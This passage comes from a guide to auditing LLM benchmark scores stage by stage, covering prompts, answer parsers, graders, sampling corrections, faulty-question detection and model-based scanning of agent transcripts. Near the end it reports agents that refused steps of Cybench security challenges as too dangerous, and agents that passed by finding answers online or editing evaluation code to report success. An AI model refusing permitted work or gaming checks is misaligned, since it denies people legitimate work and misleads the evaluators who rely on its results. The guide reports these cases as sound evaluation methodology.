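If s − f is small or differs clearly between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favourable result. An interval for the difference that includes zero isn't enough to justify assuming shared error rates, as the mathematics results show. Fiedler also recommends calculating intervals by resampling both models' replies to the same questions together, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

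Gupta and Joshi give a similar list for studies that use graders in training, adding the grader's version, the settings for extracting answers, the limit on the grader's output and the share of invalid replies. They also recommend measuring false positive and false negative rates on replies from the model under study, and again after further training, because both rates can change when the model changes how it writes its answers.

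## How can each stage be checked separately?

A benchmark score is best checked in pipeline order, because a fault in an early stage can look like a fault in a later one. For example, a reply that hit the length limit looks like a parsing failure until someone checks why it stopped. Most of the checks use saved replies, so the evaluator has to rerun the model only if the request was faulty.

### Checking the request

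The first checks are counts, which require no reading. For each model, the evaluator counts:

- replies that reached the length limit
- replies that ended at a stop string
- empty replies, and replies with reasoning but no answer
- failed requests, including error messages saved as if the model had written them

If many replies reached the limit, Verma recommends raising it and running the model again, and if almost none did, looking for the problem in the model, prompt, parser or harness. To choose a limit, Verma suggests trying several on a separate set of questions, taking the smallest one at which accuracy has levelled off, and confirming it on another set.

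The evaluator should then read a few requests exactly as the model received them. This can be difficult with agents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that an agent's instructions come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider, and that these can conflict. In one case, instructions about when to abstain conflicted with the scaffold's prompts and lowered accuracy. The evaluator should also check the agent's tools, since errors in using them accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some evaluations.

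Testing a new request means running the model again, and the replies may change for reasons unrelated to the request. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on 256 GSM8K problems with random sampling turned off. Repeating the run with the same software changed the text of only 0.86% of replies, but using a different program for one part of the model's computation changed between 52% and 55% of them. The evaluator should rerun the old request first. If that reproduces the old replies, any differences under the new request probably come from the request itself.

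### Checking the parser

The next step is to read every reply in which the parser found no answer, or a random sample if there are too many. Some will contain an answer that the parser missed, and others won't contain one.

Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) give an example of the second kind in *LogicSkills*, a formal logic benchmark. They trained a small Llama model to translate sentences into logical formulas and to construct counterexamples to arguments. Its accuracy on a different task, choosing which conclusions follow from a set of premises, fell from 36.7% to 21.3%. The share of replies with a readable choice also fell, from 97.3% to 61.0%, while accuracy on those replies hardly changed (37.7% before and 35.0% after). Many of the unreadable replies copied the options or repeated the same steps without choosing anything, so a better parser could not have recovered an answer from them.

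A wrong extraction still fills the answer field, so someone also has to read replies that the parser seemed to handle. This checker should see the question and the reply, but not the reference answer, the verdict or the extracted answer. She writes down the answer the reply gives, or notes that it gives none or is unclear, and only then compares her note with the parser's result. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends hiding a program's output from the people who check it and showing them the samples in random order.

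A check of answer extraction should compare each extracted answer with the model's reply and ignore whether the answer is correct, because an extraction error on a wrong reply often leaves the verdict unchanged. Rabern and colleagues did this for a random sample of 100 answers that GPT-4o had extracted, balanced across the benchmark's tasks. GPT-4o then judged whether each extraction was faithful to the reply, regardless of correctness, and flagged five. A person reviewed these five and ten of the others. Of the five flagged extractions, one was a clear error, in which the tested model had revised part of its answer and the extractor kept the old version. Another was ambiguous, and in the other three the reply contradicted itself. Rabern and colleagues therefore estimated the extractor's accuracy at 98% to 99%.

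This figure depends heavily on GPT-4o's judgement of its own work, because nobody read the other 85 extractions. Finding no errors in ten unflagged cases is weak evidence that the rest are correct, since it would happen about 35% of the time even if one in ten unflagged extractions were wrong. A person could read all 100 in an afternoon.

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* reports a larger check, of 500 replies that people validated by hand. The parser, a cascade, had a success rate of 98.7% and a false positive rate of 0.9%. The results also show which of its rules are risky:

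| Rule | Share of replies handled | Success rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX box | 68.4% | 94.2% | 0.3% |
| Phrase such as "the answer is" | 22.3% | 88.7% | 1.8% |
| Code block | 5.1% | 85.3% | 2.4% |
| Last line of the reply | 4.2% | 72.1% | 8.7% |

The last-line rule produced false positives 29 times as often as the box rule. A harness that records which rule found each answer would let the evaluator focus on the answers most likely to be false positives.

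However, the paper counts a parse as successful when the extracted answer matches the correct answer, so its figures don't directly measure whether the parser found the answer the model gave. Some of the parser's validity checks also depend on correctness. For sorting tasks, it accepts a list only if it contains the right numbers in the right order, and for division it accepts only a result close to the true one. If a model sorts a list wrongly, the parser rejects the answer and keeps searching. If it finds nothing else, the reply counts as unparseable and is left out of the accuracy figure, which could hide some of the model's mistakes.

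Running several parsers on the same saved replies is an easy way to find errors. When two parsers return different answers, at least one is wrong or the reply is unclear, so these replies are the best to read first. The evaluator should still read some replies on which the parsers agree, because parsers that use similar rules, such as falling back on the last number, will make many of the same mistakes.

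### Separating a new parser from a new prompt

When a parser misses many answers, evaluators often fix it and add clearer format instructions at the same time. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *FAER* and then had to work out which change had raised their scores. They were testing training methods for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on GSM8K. Their rules required the parser to read at least 90% of replies, but it fell short for the original model and all three trained versions. Of the 26 replies it could not read, 25 had ended normally, with endings such as four hash marks and the number inside a LaTeX box, and one had reached the length limit.

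Hu and colleagues wrote a more tolerant parser and added an instruction to end with four hash marks and the number. Every reply could then be parsed. To separate the two changes, they ran the original model with both prompts on 64 other problems and applied both parsers to each set of replies. They then repeated the experiment on 512 new problems, with these results:

| | Old parser | New parser |
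|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 77.3% | 85.7% |
| New prompt | 84.6% | 85.0% |

With the old prompt, the new parser raised accuracy by 8.4 points (95% interval 6.1 to 10.9). It gained 43 correct answers and lost none. With the new prompt, it gained only two correct answers, because the old parser could already read nearly all of those replies.

Comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one, as in the first attempt, gives a gain of 7.6 points. This gain is not evidence that the clearer instructions helped, because with the new parser, the new prompt scored 0.8 points lower than the old one.

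The new prompt affected the model's answers much more than that small difference suggests. It changed the final number on 80 of the 512 problems, or 15.6%. Of those, 27 went from wrong to right, 31 went from right to wrong, and 22 were wrong both times. In the smaller experiment, it changed 25% of the answers and shortened the average reply from 269 tokens to 207. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain these changes. Before the larger experiment, Hu and colleagues reran the 64 problems with both prompts, and all 128 replies matched the earlier ones character for character.

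In the smaller experiment, whether the new prompt seemed to help depended on the parser. The prompt raised accuracy by 3.1 points under the old parser and lowered it by 6.3 points under the new one, though both differences could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues recommend testing a new parser on frozen replies before changing the prompt. Their figures come from one small model, and a larger one might respond differently to the same instruction.

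### Checking the grader

A grader can be tested with answers whose correct verdict is already known. For the duck problem, with a reference answer of 18, a basic set might look like this:

| Test answer | Expected verdict | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | correct | The grader treats the reference and the reply differently |
| $18.00, "18." and "eighteen dollars" | correct | The comparison is too strict |
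| 17, 19, −18 and 180 | incorrect | The tolerance is too wide, or the grader accepts part of a number |
| "18 or 26" | incorrect | The grader accepts any mention of the reference |
| An empty reply, a single colon and "I can't answer that" | incorrect | The grader gives credit for no content |

The test in the first row is worth running on every benchmark item, because a program can submit all the reference answers. Any rejection is a fault in the pipeline. This test would immediately expose the fault in the sample GSM8K task that compares replies with the whole worked solution. Programs can also generate equivalent rewrites of the reference answers, as in Xin's test of mathematics graders. Swapping reference answers between items produces plenty of wrong answers, though a few will happen to be correct.

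For code and agent benchmarks, the evaluator can check the grader by running it on the reference solution, which should pass, and on an agent that does nothing, which should fail. The second check would have caught the fault in τ-bench that gave such an agent a score of 38%. Neither check detects grading rules so narrow that they reject correct solutions, because the developers' own solution always has the function names their tests expect. To find those rules, the evaluator needs correct solutions written differently from the reference.

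If the grader is a language model, the parser that reads its verdict needs its own tests. The tests should include a verdict that follows a long explanation and an output that breaks off before the verdict.

Prepared answers show which forms a grader handles badly, but not how often those forms occur in real replies. To measure that, people have to check samples of the grader's verdicts on real replies, both "correct" and "incorrect". Kirgis and colleagues recommend that every log include the grader's input, its rubric and its decision, so that a reviewer can see what the grader judged.

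A person can test the grader alone by judging each extracted answer against the reference and comparing her judgments with the grader's output. If she judges the whole reply instead, the comparison measures the combined errors of the parser and the grader, which is the measurement needed to check the final score.

### Estimating the true score from a sample

Suppose the pipeline marks 700 of 1,000 replies correct and 300 incorrect. People check 100 random replies from each group. They find that 2 of the "correct" ones are wrong and 20 of the "incorrect" ones are right. The estimated true accuracy is

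$$\hat{p} = 0.70 \times 0.98 + 0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.746$$

Each group has to count in proportion to its size. Pooling the 200 checked replies would give 118 correct, or 59%, but this gives too much weight to the smaller group, which supplies half of the sample.

The 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{0.70^2 \times \frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{100} + 0.30^2 \times \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{100}} \approx 0.030$$

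The true accuracy on these 1,000 items is therefore about 74.6%, give or take 3 points, and the raw score of 70% is probably too low. For predicting accuracy on other questions of the same kind, the margin grows to about 3.8 points, because the 1,000 questions are themselves a sample.

Sorting the replies by verdict before sampling gives a smaller margin of error for the same number of human checks. If people had checked 200 replies drawn from the whole set and used only their own verdicts, the margin would have been about 6 points.

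The same checks provide the error rates that statistical correction requires, but these are easy to misread. The 20% is the share of *rejected* replies that were correct. The share of *correct* replies that the pipeline credits is 68.6/74.6, or 92%, and the share of wrong replies that it credits is 1.4/25.4, or 5.5%.

Many evaluators check only the replies scored as incorrect, because that is where a model seems to have lost marks unfairly. In this example, they would add 6 points to the raw score and report 76.0%. They would miss the 2% of replies scored as correct that are actually wrong, about 14 items. This check can only raise a score, so the result is biased upwards whenever the pipeline has any false positives.

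Checking only the failures can make the score less accurate. If 10 of the 100 "correct" replies had been wrong instead of 2, the estimated accuracy would have been 69.0%. The raw score of 70% would have been one point too high, but checking only the failures would have raised it to 76%, seven points too high.

If people check 100 replies graded as correct and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. The two errors in the example are compatible with a rate of up to 7%, so the 3-point margin is only approximate. A close decision calls for checking more replies.

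### Finding faulty questions from response patterns

Checking verdicts against the reference answers can't reveal that a reference answer is wrong. Experts could review every question, but MMLU alone has about 14,000. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use the results of many models to decide which questions experts should review first.

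The idea comes from the design of exams for people. Suppose the duck problem had the wrong reference answer, $26, which is what a model gets if it forgets the muffins. Strong models would answer $18 and be marked wrong, while some weak models would make the mistake and get the point. Here are the results for six imaginary models:

| Score on the whole benchmark | 95% | 90% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
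|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit on the faulty question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The correlation between the two rows is −0.66. It should be positive for a sound question, because better models should be more likely to earn the point.

Truong and colleagues derive this from a common assumption, that a model's average score captures all the relevant information about its ability. It then follows that the chance of model i answering question j correctly has the form

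$$P(x_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. This is the Rasch model, which exam designers have used for decades. The chance rises with ability on every question, so any two questions should have a correlation of at least zero across models, and each question should correlate positively with the total score. Truong and colleagues calculate three statistics of this kind and rank the questions by how far they depart from the expected pattern. This takes about a minute for a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

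They first tested the method on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which human reviewers had already labelled invalid. It found invalid questions much faster than two simpler methods that measured how much the models disagreed. Many invalid questions appeared early in the ranking, but they quickly became rarer further down, and none of the three methods found them all.

On nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the questions that the method flagged. The 84% is the best result, although Stanford HAI's article about the work, *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), presents it as the precision across all nine. The figure doesn't measure how many of the faulty questions the method finds. A language model can save experts time by reviewing the flagged questions first and writing a short justification for the expert to check.

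Benchmark faults include unclear questions, wrong reference answers and grading errors. In one case, the reference answer was "$5" and the grader rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". Fixing such faults can change rankings a lot. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last among the models compared before the benchmark was revised, and second afterwards.

The method can't detect a faulty question on which every model gets the same score, because there is no variation to correlate. For example, if the reference answer is wrong and all the models answer correctly, they all score zero. The method can also flag sound questions, because a benchmark that tests several skills may contain valid questions on which generally weaker models do better. Experts therefore make the final decision. If a parser misreads many of a strong model's replies, the model's total score is too low and the correlations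 become less reliable, so the parser should be checked first.

### Reading agent transcripts with a model

An agent's *transcript*, the record of its messages, tool calls and results, can run to thousands of steps. Evaluators can use a language model to search transcripts for problems, then check a sample of its findings by hand. In Inspect, the programs that run this search are called scanners. According to UK AISI's *Scanners*, they can run during an evaluation or later on saved logs. They save their findings in a separate folder and often report only the transcripts in which they detect something.

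Dubois and colleagues show the process on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges that agents attempted ten times each. Scores were unexpectedly low:

1. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts. In several, the agent had declined important steps as too dangerous or had stopped halfway.
2. They searched all the transcripts for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". This missed many refusals, because models worded them differently.
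3. They wrote instructions for a language model to sort each transcript into one of four groups, from no refusal to complete refusal. In early trials, the model sometimes carried on with the cybersecurity task instead of classifying the transcript, so they made the instructions clearer.
4. A researcher labelled 400 samples by hand, and they compared these labels with the model's.

The model's F1 for detecting refusals was 0.998, and 99.0% of its labels across all four groups were correct. An F1 of 0.998 means precision and recall were each at least 99.6%. The paper names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in describing this test, so it isn't clear which model achieved these results.

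Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, but other problems may be harder to find. One researcher labelled the samples alone, whereas the paper recommends several raters for more subjective features. After reviewing the errors, the researchers widened the definition of an indirect refusal and compared the scanner with the same validation set again. A fresh sample would test the new definition more fairly, because they had already used the validation set to improve it.

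Scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues recommend asking for an explanation before the label and a reference to the passage that supports the label. If a scanner reports only positive cases, people also have to read some of the transcripts it didn't flag to estimate how much it missed.

Both passed and failed runs need this kind of review. Kirgis and colleagues list failures caused by the evaluation itself. For example, a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, made Claude Sonnet 4.5's result 16% too low. They also list passes that agents hadn't earned, because the agents found the answers online or changed the evaluation code to report success. In their own review of τ-bench's airline tasks, they found that errors and ambiguities had lowered the best agents' results by nearly 50% on a measure that counts a task only if the agent solves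 it in all five attempts.

### What a report should disclose

A reader can judge a score only if the report describes each stage and the checks on it:

| Part of the evaluation | What to report |
|---|---|
| Request | The full prompt, with its template, examples and their order; the length limit and stop strings; typical and unusually long reply lengths; the number of cut-off, empty and failed replies; the rule for retries |
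| Parser | The exact rules and their version; how they treat commas, units and several possible answers; the policy for missing answers; the share of replies parsed for each model |
| Grader | The code or model version, the grading prompt and any tolerance; the results on known answers; the number of unscored items |
| Questions | The dataset version; every question removed or corrected, with the reason |
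| Human checks | How many replies people read in each group, how they chose them, what they could see, and how many errors they found |
| Result | The raw score, any corrected score and its margin; for comparisons, the number of items that changed in each direction |

The version of a model or dataset has to be fixed. Verma warns against labels such as "main", which can point to different files a month later, and suggests that software reject any run whose record lacks required details such as the grader's version. Reports that compare models should also state whether every model received the same prompt or each had its own template, because these are different experiments.

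Publishing the raw replies, extracted answers and verdicts lets other people repeat the checks. The leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release logs along with their scores. If privacy or the need to keep questions secret prevents this, evaluators can still publish the counts from the human checks.

For the sampling example, a short statement would be enough: "The raw score was 70.0% on 1,000 items. Reviewers who couldn't see the verdicts read 100 random replies marked correct and 100 marked incorrect. They disagreed with 2 of the 'correct' verdicts and 20 of the 'incorrect' ones. The estimated accuracy on these items is 74.6%, plus or minus 3 points."
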